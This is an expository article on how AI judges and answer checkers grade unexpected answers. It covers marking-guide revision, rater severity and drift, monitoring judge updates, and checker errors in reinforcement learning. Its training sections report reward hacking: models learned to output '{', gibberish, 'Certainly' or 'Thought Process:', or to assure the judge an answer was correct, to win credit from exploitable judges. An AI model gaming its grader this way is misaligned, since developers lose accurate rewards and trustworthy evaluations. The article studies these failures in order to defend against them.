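| Ruling | First mark awarded, because the answer shows knowledge of a hardwood |
| New line | "Accept a manufactured board if the answer names the hardwood that makes up most of it" |
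| Version | 1.1, with the date and the examiner's name |
| Regrade | First mark, all answers |

The last entry covers all answers because the referred ones are rarely the only ones affected. Another candidate may have written "beech ply" and received a confident rejection that nobody reviewed. Under German law, examiners must apply the same standards for a task to every script. Nagl proposes keeping one numbered version of the guide and applying each correction to all the scripts. An AI judge makes this practical because it can quickly regrade one criterion across thousands of answers.

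Some marks will go down, such as that of a candidate whose answer "oak-veneered MDF" the judge had previously accepted. The institution should decide before grading starts whether it will lower marks already released. Other marks may change only because the judge ran again, so a person should check every change that the new line doesn't explain. For a benchmark, the evaluator has to rescore every model and publish the version number with the results, because scores under versions 1.0 and 1.1 are not comparable.

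Examiners discover some unforeseen answers only when a candidate objects. In Germany, they must then reconsider their grading if the objection is substantiated, and Nagl notes that no other body can do it for them. A benchmark can similarly let developers challenge a verdict, as long as a successful challenge leads to regrading every model, not only theirs.

### Whether revision bends the standard

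One objection to changing a guide after reading the answers is that the standard may drift towards whatever the candidates or models produced, and then it no longer tests them.

There is some evidence that people revise their criteria as they see more outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) reports a study of nine practitioners who built automatic checks for the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. The model's standard task was to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describe them. The practitioners rated outputs good or bad, and their ratings helped to select the checks. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the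 outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

The researchers call this criteria drift. They argue that people need criteria to grade outputs, but find out what their criteria are by grading. The practitioners had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so the study can't show whether their criteria would have settled eventually. The researchers doubt it, because the practitioners kept adapting their criteria to the outputs. They compare the practitioners to teachers who adjust a rubric as they mark and then regrade the earlier work. One participant showed why regrading matters by twice giving a bad rating to an output that did not seem bad, just to be consistent with earlier ratings.

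The change from "all" to "most" is the kind of revision the objection is about. The two practitioners relaxed the rule after seeing what the model produced, and the study doesn't report that they had found the stricter rule to be a mistake. The plywood ruling is different because the principle for giving credit stayed the same, and the examiner could have written the new line before the exam if plywood had come to mind. That seems to be the right test for an amendment. If the only argument for a change is that many answers fail without it, the examiner is lowering the standard.

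A guide that is never revised is also biased, because it favours candidates who think like the person who wrote it. That bias is why valid but unexpected answers get marked down in the first place. I think the objection justifies restricting how people revise a guide, but not forbidding revision.

The most useful restriction is to keep the person who rules on an answer from knowing which model wrote it or how the ruling would affect the results. This matters especially when a company grades its own model, because amendments that are each reasonable could all happen to favour that model. An outsider can check for this by using the record of changes to count how many marks each amendment gave to each model. The evaluator can also publish the scores under both the original and the final guide. If the rankings differ, readers can look up the amendments responsible and judge whether they follow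 from the principle of credit.

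## Keeping the standard steady across runs, judges and model updates

A numbered guide fixes the written standard, but a candidate's mark also depends on who applies it. Examiners differ in severity, which is how harshly they mark answers of equal quality on average. One examiner's severity can change over time, which measurement researchers call rater drift. AI judges have both problems, and a provider can replace the model behind a judge without telling anyone.

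### Severity and drift in human markers

Two markers can agree about which answers are better and still give very different marks. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes describes 18 trained raters who marked 307 essays by learners of German on a four-level scale. Two of the raters marked the same 21 essays and gave the same level to only 5. On the other 16, the same rater was always more generous, by one level on 10 essays and by two levels on 6.

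A rater's severity can change from one day to the next. Congdon and McQueen (2000), reviewed in Park's *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (2011), studied 16 raters who marked the work of 8,285 primary-school pupils over seven days. They estimated each rater's severity separately for each day and found that it differed between raters and between days for the same rater. This suggests measuring severity again on each occasion.

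Feedback doesn't reliably stop drift. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, tracked raters' severity over five periods and reported it to their supervisors. The raters moved towards the average, but according to Park, a controlled comparison did not show that the feedback worked. Park also reviews a study of a clinical skills exam in which adjusting scores afterwards for rater severity helped for one to two months, but was useless or even harmful after five or six months.

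Hughes and Keeling (1984) found that essays got higher scores when they followed a poor essay, and giving the markers model essays did not remove the effect. An AI judge that grades each answer in a separate call can't be affected this way, but one that grades a batch in a single prompt might be.

In a large exam, much of the drift averages out across human raters. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) analysed 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters on American school tests gave to answers with known grades. The raters as a group did not become more or less accurate over time, though individuals varied from day to day. In *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, the scoring company Measurement Incorporated estimated that drift in another programme had changed pupils' results by less than one point on scales of 432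 to 582 points. A single AI judge often grades every answer, so its drift affects every candidate in the same way and does not average out.

### The many-facet Rasch model

To separate a marker's severity from the quality of the answers, researchers often use the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which treats an automated grader as one more rater, gives it in this form:

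log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives k marks, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability that the rater gives one mark fewer. θ is the quality of the answer (strictly, the ability of the person who wrote it), δ is the difficulty of the question, λ is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the threshold for reaching k marks. These last four are on the same scale, measured in logits.

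Suppose an answer of quality 1.5 is given to a two-mark question of difficulty 0.5, with thresholds of −0.5 for the first mark and 0.5 for the second. For a rater of severity 0, the log-odds of one mark over none are 1.5 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5, or odds of about 4.5 to 1. The log-odds of two marks over one are 0.5, or about 1.6 to 1. The probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 marks are therefore in the ratio 1 : 4.5 : 7.4. If severity rises by one, both log-odds fall by one and the ratio becomes 1 : 1.6 : 1.

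| Severity | 0 marks | 1 mark | 2 marks | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 35% | 57% | 1.50 |
| 1 | 27% | 45% | 27% | 1.00 |

The most likely mark for the same answer falls from 2 to 1. For an excellent answer, of quality 4.5, the chance of full marks falls only from 97% to 92%.

The model can estimate raters' severity only if their workloads overlap. In Eckes's data, one rater marked two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles so that the model could compare all 18 raters. Overlap is easy to arrange with AI judges, because every judge can grade every answer.

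The basic model gives each rater a single severity for all answers. It also assumes that raters are equally consistent and that the order of marking doesn't matter, as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out. A judge that is fair to ordinary answers but harsh on unusual ones breaks the single-severity assumption. *Rating the Raters* (2026) recommends treating poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the quality being measured, so an analyst should look at which answers fit badly.

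An analyst can also add terms to the model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the model to AI raters of summaries and includes a term for each aspect of quality they score. Here, the useful addition is an extra severity term that applies only to valid but unexpected answers. If this term equals 1, such an answer loses as much as in the table, even though the judge's general severity is still 0.

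### How much AI judges differ

AI judges differ in severity far more than trained people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each. On the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Yet the correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a team that chose its judge by correlation would not have noticed the 219-point difference. On a set of English essays, the average scores of two trained people differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the AI judges differed by 15 to 33%.

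AI judges can be more lenient than people. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), a language model was the most lenient grader, an older machine-learning system was the strictest, and people came in between. Rewording the scoring guide can also change which judges are harsher. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the guide, the order of the judges from lenient to harsh stayed much the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56). A team therefore has to measure its judges' severity on its own task, with its own guide.

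Generalizability theory shows which of these differences matter most. It splits the variation in scores into parts that come from the answers, the judges, the repeated runs and their combinations. The table gives Sunkavalli's results for the Brazilian essays.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between their set topics | 60.2% |
| Some judges are harsher than others | 16.7% |
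| Judges disagree about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Judges' severity varies with the topic | 1.0% |
| The same judge scores the same essay differently on another run | 7.8% |

Only the first row reflects the answers. The other rows add up to 39.8%, the error in a single score from one judge. Averaging three runs of that judge cuts the last row to 2.6% and the total error to 34.6%. Averaging one run from each of three judges divides every error row by three and cuts the total to 13.3%, provided the judges are typical of this group. Extra runs of the same judge are therefore a poor use of money here. Much of the variation between runs came from the randomness setting, and switching that off changed the judges' average severity by no more than 9 points.

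The same analysis can include the scoring guide as another source. To measure its effect, a team grades the same answers with several versions of the guide that should mean the same thing. Sunkavalli's main experiment used one version, so the table doesn't show how much the wording contributes.

Neither generalizability theory nor the Rasch model can detect an error that every judge makes. If all 12 judges give "elm" a zero on every run, the analysis attributes the low score to the answer, and the judges look consistent.

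### What happens when the model changes

Sunkavalli also compared older and newer models from the same provider on the Brazilian essays.

| Change of judge | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would see scores fall by 133 points even if the pupils wrote equally well. Schools can't predict whether an update will raise or lower scores, since the two Sonnet updates moved them in opposite directions. A newer model isn't always a better judge either. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge search results, and on one benchmark Gemini Flash did best at version 3.6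 and then declined. The effect of an update also depended on the prompt.

Updating a judge model can change how it ranks and separates answers, as well as its average score. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open models on several hundred machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen was mostly just more lenient. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific assessment of each one. The new Gemma ranked the proposals in a different order. If a team had used it to pick the best 30%, 39% of the selection would have changed, 35 percentage points more than between two runs of the same version.

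Gemma's average hardly changed between versions, so checking only the average would have missed two larger changes. The new version was 0.11 standard deviations stricter overall, with an interval that included zero, but it was 0.80 stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest.

Zhang and Yang did not look separately at valid but unexpected answers. The same thing can happen to such answers, and more easily because they are rare. Suppose a judge grades 800 correct answers before and after an update.

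| Correct answers | Rejected before | Rejected after |
|---|---|---|
| 760 ordinary | 76 (10%) | 60 (8%) |
| 40 unexpected | 4 (10%) | 20 (50%) |
| All 800 | 80 (10%) | 80 (10%) |

The overall false rejection rate is the same, but half the unexpected answers now fail. The new version may also give the same verdicts on every run, so a consistency check would not reveal the problem either.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found a similar effect when monitoring the quality of an AI product. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected a mild decline in just one of them, but a monitor that followed each topic separately did. For the same reason, unexpected answers need to be counted separately from the rest.

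### A monitoring set

Exam boards check for drift by adding seeded answers, which already have an agreed grade, to the markers' work unannounced. Seeded answers made up 5% of the answers in the American school tests described above. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, say that designers of a scoring system should decide before scoring starts how to choose these answers and mix them in. For language models, they also ask for evidence that scores are reproducible over time.

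For an AI judge, seeded answers should go through the same prompt, evidence search and scoring program as the real ones. A set for testing whether the judge marks down valid but unexpected answers could have four parts.

| Part | Number | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers from across the range of marks | 100 | A change in general severity, or scores that bunch on one value |
| Valid but unusual answers | 78 per check | More false rejections |
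| Wrong answers that look equally unusual | 78 per check | More false acceptances |
| Fixed answers of all kinds, graded with every batch | 12 | An unannounced change of model |

The figure of 100 ordinary answers comes from Sunkavalli's results. Comparing old and new scores for 20 essays would usually have caught four of the five updates, but detecting the smallest shift, of 19 points, would have taken about 100. The 12 fixed answers also follow Sunkavalli, who had every judge rescore 12 essays at intervals with the randomness switched off.

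The 78 valid unusual answers are enough to detect a rise in false rejections from 10% to 20% if the alarm goes off at 13 or more rejections. That alarm would go off 4.5% of the time if the true rate were still 10%, and 81% of the time if it had risen to 20%. Twenty answers, with an alarm at 5 or more rejections, would give about as many false alarms but miss the rise 63% of the time. A set of answers large enough to monitor average severity can therefore be much too small to monitor false rejections.

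The figure of 78 applies when the 10% is well established and each check draws its answers at random from a larger bank. If the old rate comes from a sample no bigger than the new one, each sample needs about 157 answers. For a planned update, it is better to have both versions grade the same answers and count the verdicts that change. If 15% change from accepted to rejected and 5% change the other way, about 120 answers are enough for a similar chance of detection, and 66 are enough if every change is a new rejection.

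A team that repeats the check often will get false alarms. If each check has a 4.5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 checks is about 60%. Li tried a common method that retests the judge after every new score, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

Li's alternative is a running total that the team can check as often as it likes. A simple version starts at 1, doubles whenever the judge rejects a valid unusual answer, and shrinks to eight ninths of its value whenever the judge accepts one. At a false rejection rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the total does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. At a rate of 20%, it reaches 20 after roughly 75 answers on average. The team should restart the total at 1 for each new period, because a long run of accepted answers pushes it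 close to zero and would delay a later alarm. The 5% limit then applies to each period separately.

The unusual answers should cover the different kinds described at the start, such as alternative methods and defensible minority views. The overall rejection rate can still hide a problem with one kind. With 13 answers of each of six kinds, if the judge rejected 10% of five kinds, it would have to reject 70% of the sixth before the overall rate reached 20%. It helps to look at the rate for each kind after every check and add more answers of any kind that looks worse.

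Once a seeded answer appears in the guide or is used to tune the prompt, it is no longer a fair test and needs replacing. When an examiner amends the guide, people have to confirm the agreed grades under the new version. Because the team chose the answers in the set, their rejection rate is not an estimate of the rate in live work. In Zhang and Yang's study, Gemma's shift was almost three times as large on a purpose-built test set as on the other proposals.

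### When to recalibrate

The team should run the whole set before it changes the model, prompt, guide, evidence source or randomness setting, and also on a schedule, since a provider may change a hosted model without notice. There is no well-tested interval for AI judges, but monthly is a cautious start because corrections for human markers' severity lasted only a month or two. If one of the 12 fixed answers gets an unexpected score, the team should rerun that answer, and run the whole set if the score is still unexpected. Even if the judge hasn't changed, a new cohort or a new model under test may produce kinds of answers that the set lacks.

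The right response depends on what has changed. The first three rows below follow Zhang and Yang's recommendations, and the last extends them to unexpected answers.

| Result of the check | Response |
|---|---|
| Scores move by about the same amount everywhere | Estimate the shift from human-graded answers and correct for it |
| The order of the answers changes by more than it does between runs of one version | Keep the old version, or regrade everything with the new one |
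| Most scores land on one value | Do not use the new version |
| Ordinary answers are steady but more valid unusual ones fail | Keep the old version, or send rejections of unusual answers to a person while the team corrects the guide or the evidence |

Correcting the average would not solve the problem in the last row. Sunkavalli tried this with Nova Lite, one of the harshest judges, at a pass mark of 600. Without correction, human graders passed but the judge failed 56% of essays. Adding a fixed number of points, estimated from 100 human-graded essays, reduced this to 10%. But, as with elm and pine, the opposite error became more common. The share of essays that human graders failed and the judge passed rose from 1% to 16%.

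After a confirmed alarm, the team should also regrade the answers that the judge has marked since the last clean check. The team may need the old version of the judge to do this, and it might no longer be available. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study because the provider classed it as a legacy model. It is therefore safest to run the old and new versions side by side as soon as a replacement comes out, and to store the old version's verdicts on the whole monitoring set.

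## When the grade is used to train a model

When a developer trains a model on a judge's grades, a false rejection makes the model less likely to give that valid answer again.

This kind of training is a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, and a checker, either an AI judge or an ordinary program, grades each attempt. The grade serves as a reward, and training adjusts the model to make well-rewarded answers more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely.

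A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer only with the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers a question eight times. Four answers reach the correct result by the usual method, one reaches it by an unusual method, and three are wrong. A correct answer should earn a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.

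| | Unusual answer credited | Unusual answer rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.484 | 0.5 |
| Advantage of each usual correct answer | +0.77 | +1 |
| Advantage of the unusual correct answer | +0.77 | −1 |
| Advantage of each wrong answer | −1.29 | −1 |

When the judge rejects a valid but unexpected answer, training pushes the model away from that answer's method as hard as from mistakes. It also pushes the model harder towards the usual method, and less hard away from wrong answers, than if the judge had accepted the answer.

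On a hard question, the unusual answer may be the only correct one of the eight. If the checker accepts it, the answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. If the checker rejects it, all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### How often training checkers reject correct answers

Much of the training of models in mathematics uses rule-based answer checkers, programs that extract the final answer and compare it with a reference using hand-written rules. They rarely accept a wrong answer, but they can reject a correct one written in a different form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejected 45° because the reference was π/4.

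The audit of 226,000 rejected responses mentioned earlier is from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). They had a model answer a large set of mathematics problems four times each and kept the responses that a popular checker marked wrong. Two language models then compared these responses with the reference answers. Both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct, and a manual check of 200 of those found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, so it does not show how often the checker rejects a correct answer.

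Huang's team measured the second quantity. On four mathematics datasets, three rule-based checkers accepted between 78% and 95% of a strong model's correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35%, 47% and 58%. They also did worse on the answers of stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are more complicated. Settings also matter. Two of the four checkers that Xin tested were configurations of the same software library, yet they disagreed on half of the equivalent answers.

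Most of these rejected answers were unusual in form rather than method. A checker that is given only the final answer will accept any method that produces it in the expected form. An unusual method may be rejected when it leads to an expression that looks different, when an AI judge grades the working, or when software tests require the details of one particular solution.

The errors also tend to cluster. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), Xin found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on answers to the same question. By the formula used for Kohli's nine judges, the errors on eight answers then carry only as much information as about 1.7 independent errors. Some of the correlation may arise because some questions are harder than others. Still, a checker that fails on one correct answer to a question will often fail on the other correct answers.

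Clustered errors can remove whole questions from training. Early in one of Xu's training runs, the rule-based checker found no correct answer among the eight attempts for about 50% of questions. When language models regraded the attempts, that share fell to 35%. On the other 15% of questions, the model being trained had answered correctly at least once but received no reward for it.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

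Whether such errors do lasting damage depends more on their kind than on their rate, according to Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies. Random errors, which are unrelated to what the answer says, mostly slow learning down. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Rate or Fate?*, using a simplified mathematical model. As long as the false acceptance and false rejection rates add up to less than 1, correct answers still get a higher advantage than wrong ones on average, so the model being trained keeps moving in the right direction, only more slowly.

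Slower learning can still produce a worse model if training stops after a fixed number of steps. Tolerance for wrong rewards also varies between models. In one study from the review, a Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% after normal training. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, so the model can learn to avoid or trigger it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with checkers they had designed to make errors. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer.

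One checker rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark. The models learned to stop using the mark and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker. Another checker rejected every correct answer in English, and at first nearly all correct answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to repeat English words, which made the language-identification program misidentify the language. As with the first checker, both models became accurate, but after a longer delay.

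The paper classes these outcomes as delayed training because accuracy recovered, but it recovered because the models stopped giving the kind of answer that the checker rejected. A graph of accuracy doesn't show this change, which is harmful if you want models to keep giving valid but unexpected answers.

The model can also avoid the error only if it has another way to answer. It can drop a formatting mark that the checker rejects, but it can't do much about a question whose correct answer the checker can't read. Egashira's group points out that if a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the model gets no useful signal there and stops improving. This may be why natural false rejections lowered final accuracy in Xu's experiments, although the fixed length of training could also explain it.

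False acceptances did more harm when the models could learn to trigger them. One of Egashira's checkers accepted answers that were close to correct. By about step 50 it was accepting almost everything, and the models stopped improving. Other checkers accepted any answer containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached only 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Models that learned to write "Certainly" still did the calculation, but those rewarded for "python" wrote code-like text and made up its output.

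Not every repeated false acceptance is exploitable in this way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied software tests that pass the same wrong program every time, so the error does not average out as a random one would. The leaky tests raised the rewards during training, but Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on new tasks did not change. The wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps.

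The error rates found in an audit before training can therefore be much higher or lower than those during training. In Egashira's experiments, the checker that rejected English started with a false rejection rate near 100%, which fell quickly as the model changed its answers. The false acceptance rate of the checker that accepted near misses rose to almost 100%. Fewer false acceptances at the start don't guarantee better results either. When the team halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing errors on only one side of the true answer, the final results were worse, probably because the models learned to overestimate or underestimate.

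### Whether false rejections reduce the variety of methods

Training narrows the range of correct answers a model gives, even when the checker makes no mistakes. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a set of tasks with several correct solutions each, such as colouring a graph or writing a short program. Their checker tests whether an answer is correct and identifies which solution it is.

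Variety here is the chance that two correct answers to the same question use different solutions. If four of five correct answers use one method and the fifth uses another, variety is 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. For Qwen2.5-3B, variety fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training methods and five kinds of task. On the programming tasks, the model solved 73 of 128 problems in more than one way before training, but only 22 after one of the training methods.

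In the eight-answer example, a checker that credits all five correct answers gives each the same advantage, but training reinforces the usual method four times and the unusual one once. The usual method then appears even more often in the next round. In Rad's mathematical model, the correct method that was most common at the start eventually displaces all the others. Once a method is so rare that the model being trained never tries it, later rewards cannot bring it back.

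A false rejection should speed this up, since training then discourages the unusual method instead of slightly encouraging it. Egashira's experiment with English answers shows such an effect for language, but changing the language of an answer is different from changing the solution method. d'Aliberti's tasks would suit a direct test. Researchers could deliberately make the checker reject one valid solution, then compare the variety of solutions after training with the variety produced under a fair checker.

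The remedies for lost variety depend on the checker accepting unusual answers. d'Aliberti's team stores one correct example of each solution the model has found and has the model practise all of them equally often. This improved both accuracy and variety, but an answer the checker rejects never enters the store. *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus that most strongly rewards correct answers the model rarely gives. The bonus is zero for any answer marked wrong, and the paper notes that false rejections "suppress valid-space exploration".

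*DARL* (2026) addresses a similar problem in training without a checker, where the reward is the probability the model assigns to a reference answer. It rewards controlled variation around the reference so that the model does not learn only that answer.

### Openness and exploitation

A more flexible checker, such as an AI judge, can help avoid false rejections, but AI judges tend to be lenient, especially without a reference answer. A model in training can find the answers that they wrongly accept. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" because the judge gave credit for them.

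Huang's team ran into this conflict when it trained a small AI judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, to recognise correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The share it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and a smaller share of the answers it accepted were wrong. But after about 450 steps of training another model with this judge, that model began to answer with a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the judge accepted. In a similar run on general science, the trained model scored 35.9% on a hard test, slightly below its 36.4% before training.

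The judge was easy to exploit because it could mark meaningless text, such as a bracket or gibberish, as correct, not because it accepted valid answers in unexpected forms. A judge can have one of these properties without the other, as a comparison of two other judges in Huang's study shows.

| Judge | Correct answers recognised after a rule-based rejection | Share of its acceptances that were right | Highest success rate among six groups of tricks |
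|---|---|---|---|
| General-Verifier | 86% | 90% | 28.5% |
| xVerify-3B | 78% | 90% | 1.1% |

The tricks included empty symbols, gibberish and sentences assuring the judge that the answer was correct. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose General-Verifier. xVerify-3B gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, which leaves less text for a trick to influence. When the team trained a model with xVerify-3B, the rewards stayed within 0.004 of those from GPT-4o, the trusted grader, and there was no collapse late in training.

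This result comes from mathematics with reference answers, where the judge only has to recognise the same answer in another form. Open-ended work is harder because the judge must also decide what counts as good. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe that many training rubrics in effect describe one ideal answer. Their judge compares two answers, writes criteria for the differences it finds, and scores the pair on each criterion. An answer can then earn credit for a strength that was not listed in advance. Separate program checks enforce fixed requirements such as length. Training with these rewards worked better than training with a conventional reward model, but the results do not show how the judge treats valid answers that are unusual.

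### A second look at rejected answers

In two-stage checking, a rule-based checker grades every answer, and an AI judge looks again only at those the checker rejects. The aim is to keep the strictness of rules while recovering some of the correct answers they miss.

TinyV, the small judge that Xu's team built for this second stage, added only 6% to the training time. The average score on four mathematics tests rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Most of the gain came from one test, which the team had built from questions whose answers are hard to check. Without that test, the averages rise by about 0.2 and 1.6 points. The team had also chosen training questions on which the rule-based checker was known to reject correct answers, so the benefit on ordinary questions may be smaller.

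When Huang's team used a general-purpose model for the second stage of the checker, scores rose by an average of 2.3 points across six mathematics tests, but training took 26% longer. On general science, where the rule-based checker rejected over half of the correct answers, a two-stage checker raised scores by 3.6 points.

The strict first stage does not protect against exploitation. It rejects a "{" but then passes it to the second judge, whose acceptance is final. The judge that accepted gibberish was the second stage of such a system. The general-purpose model in Huang's successful run was also vulnerable. It accepted 23.6% of empty symbols when the researchers tested it on them directly. The model in training never found this weakness, perhaps because it was not capable enough, so a stronger model might find it.

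Other remedies address different errors, and evidence that one works says little about the rest.

| Remedy | Error in the test | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second look at rejected answers (Xu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues) | Natural false rejections | Gains of about 2 to 4 points | The second judge may be exploitable |
| Adjusting the training updates for known error rates (reviewed by Gupta and Joshi) | Random errors and rejections caused by format | Gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points with real rule-based checkers | Failed when the reference answers were wrong |
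| Training the judge on known tricks (also reviewed there) | Exploitable false acceptances | False acceptances fell from 655 to 42 per run on average | Newly found tricks still worked 9 to 31% of the time |
| Using a perfect checker on some steps (Egashira and colleagues) | Exploitable false acceptances | One step in ten mostly cured a plateau, and one in two prevented collapse | Needs a perfect checker |
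| Practising stored solutions (d'Aliberti and colleagues) | Loss of variety with a correct checker | Higher accuracy and more variety | Can't store a rejected solution |

Adjusting for an average error rate also treats all rejected answers alike, so it can't restore credit to a valid but unusual one. Of the remedies in the table, only the second look can. It makes sense to choose the second judge by how well it resists tricks as well as by how many correct answers it recovers. It also makes sense to fix simple faults in the rules, such as the handling of spaces, before adding a judge.

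The second judge will sometimes be unsure. FactForm gives half credit in that case, but under the group-relative rule, half credit can count as much as full credit. If one answer out of eight gets half a mark and the others get nothing, its advantage is +2.65, the same as for a full mark, because the standard deviation that the rule divides by has also halved. On hard questions, the model would learn to write answers that leave the judge unsure. It is safer to leave undecided answers out of the update and send a sample of them to a better grader. Undecided answers would still have an edge over wrong ones, which training pushes down, so the developer should watch whether the share of undecided answers grows.

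Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a model, 44 of which used one from the Qwen family. A developer training a larger model therefore needs to take measurements during that run. At regular intervals, a trusted grader can mark a sample of the model's current answers, including some that the checker rejected. If the checker's rewards rise while the trusted grades do not, the model has probably found a way to exploit the checker. The grader can also count how many different valid methods the model still uses in the sample, which accuracy alone does not measure.

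## Grading work that may be beyond the graders

Much of the advice so far assumes that an expert with enough time can tell whether an unexpected answer is right. That assumption becomes less safe as models improve, because the answer may be better than the reference.

Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 reference answers are wrong. A model that answers half the questions correctly makes 500 errors, and the grader also rejects about 15 of its correct answers because of the bad references, so about 3% of the answers marked wrong are actually correct. A model that answers 98% correctly makes only 20 errors, but the grader rejects about 29 of its correct answers for the same reason, so about 60% of the answers marked wrong are actually correct.

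Physics benchmarks seem to have reached this point. Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine 308 apparent errors on six benchmarks. The physicists blamed faulty questions or references for 194 of them, the grader for 95 and the model for only 19. On four of the benchmarks, they looked only at questions where the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, so they could not find false acceptances there. On the other two, they reviewed questions whether or not the model seemed to fail, and still found 51 benchmark errors and only 7 model errors.

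### Settling a disagreement with the answer key

Chandra and colleagues, whose physicists found errors in their own solutions after GPT-6 Astra disagreed with them, had tried to make grading as mechanical as possible. Answers to calculations in theoretical physics are often formulas, which can be written in many equivalent ways. The team thought that having an AI judge convert each formula to a standard notation would add another source of error, so they put numbers into the questions instead. For example, one contributor had asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into photons in a solid. The final version gives values such as the axion's mass and speed, and asks for the rate as a number.

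Such numbers are hard to guess, so a match is strong evidence that the model did the calculation properly. A mismatch is weaker evidence that the model made a mistake, since the contributor's answer may be the wrong one. The team therefore took Astra's apparent errors back to the contributors instead of simply counting them.

This procedure has two weaknesses. First, if a model and a contributor make the same mistake, their answers match and nobody investigates. This is more likely when the contributor has used AI to help solve the problem, as some did. Second, an expert who sees the model's answer first may look for errors only until the two results agree. To reduce both risks, an evaluator can give a second expert the two derivations without saying whose they are. The expert finds the first line where they differ and decides which version is correct, perhaps by working out a simple special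 case. The evaluator can also have experts check a random sample of the matching answers.

Some disagreements arise because the question is underspecified. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found two prompts that did not fully specify a convention. One asks for a series for π but does not give the value of N, a whole number that the method requires. The key now accepts answers based on N = 1 or N = 2, because the tested models used those values. A future model's answer using N = 3 could be just as correct and still fail, so the team advises checking other values by hand.

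Ansari and colleagues had their auditors decide whether the question and the reference answer were sound before deciding whether the model was right. One question on the CritPt benchmark asks for the lowest energy of a lattice of quantum spins, with the strength of the interactions set to 1. The question doesn't specify whether that strength multiplies Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Each interaction is a product of two of them, so the two readings give energies that differ by a factor of four. If the reference answer used one reading, a judge would probably mistake a valid answer based on the other for a careless error. The auditor fixed the question by writing out the energy formula.

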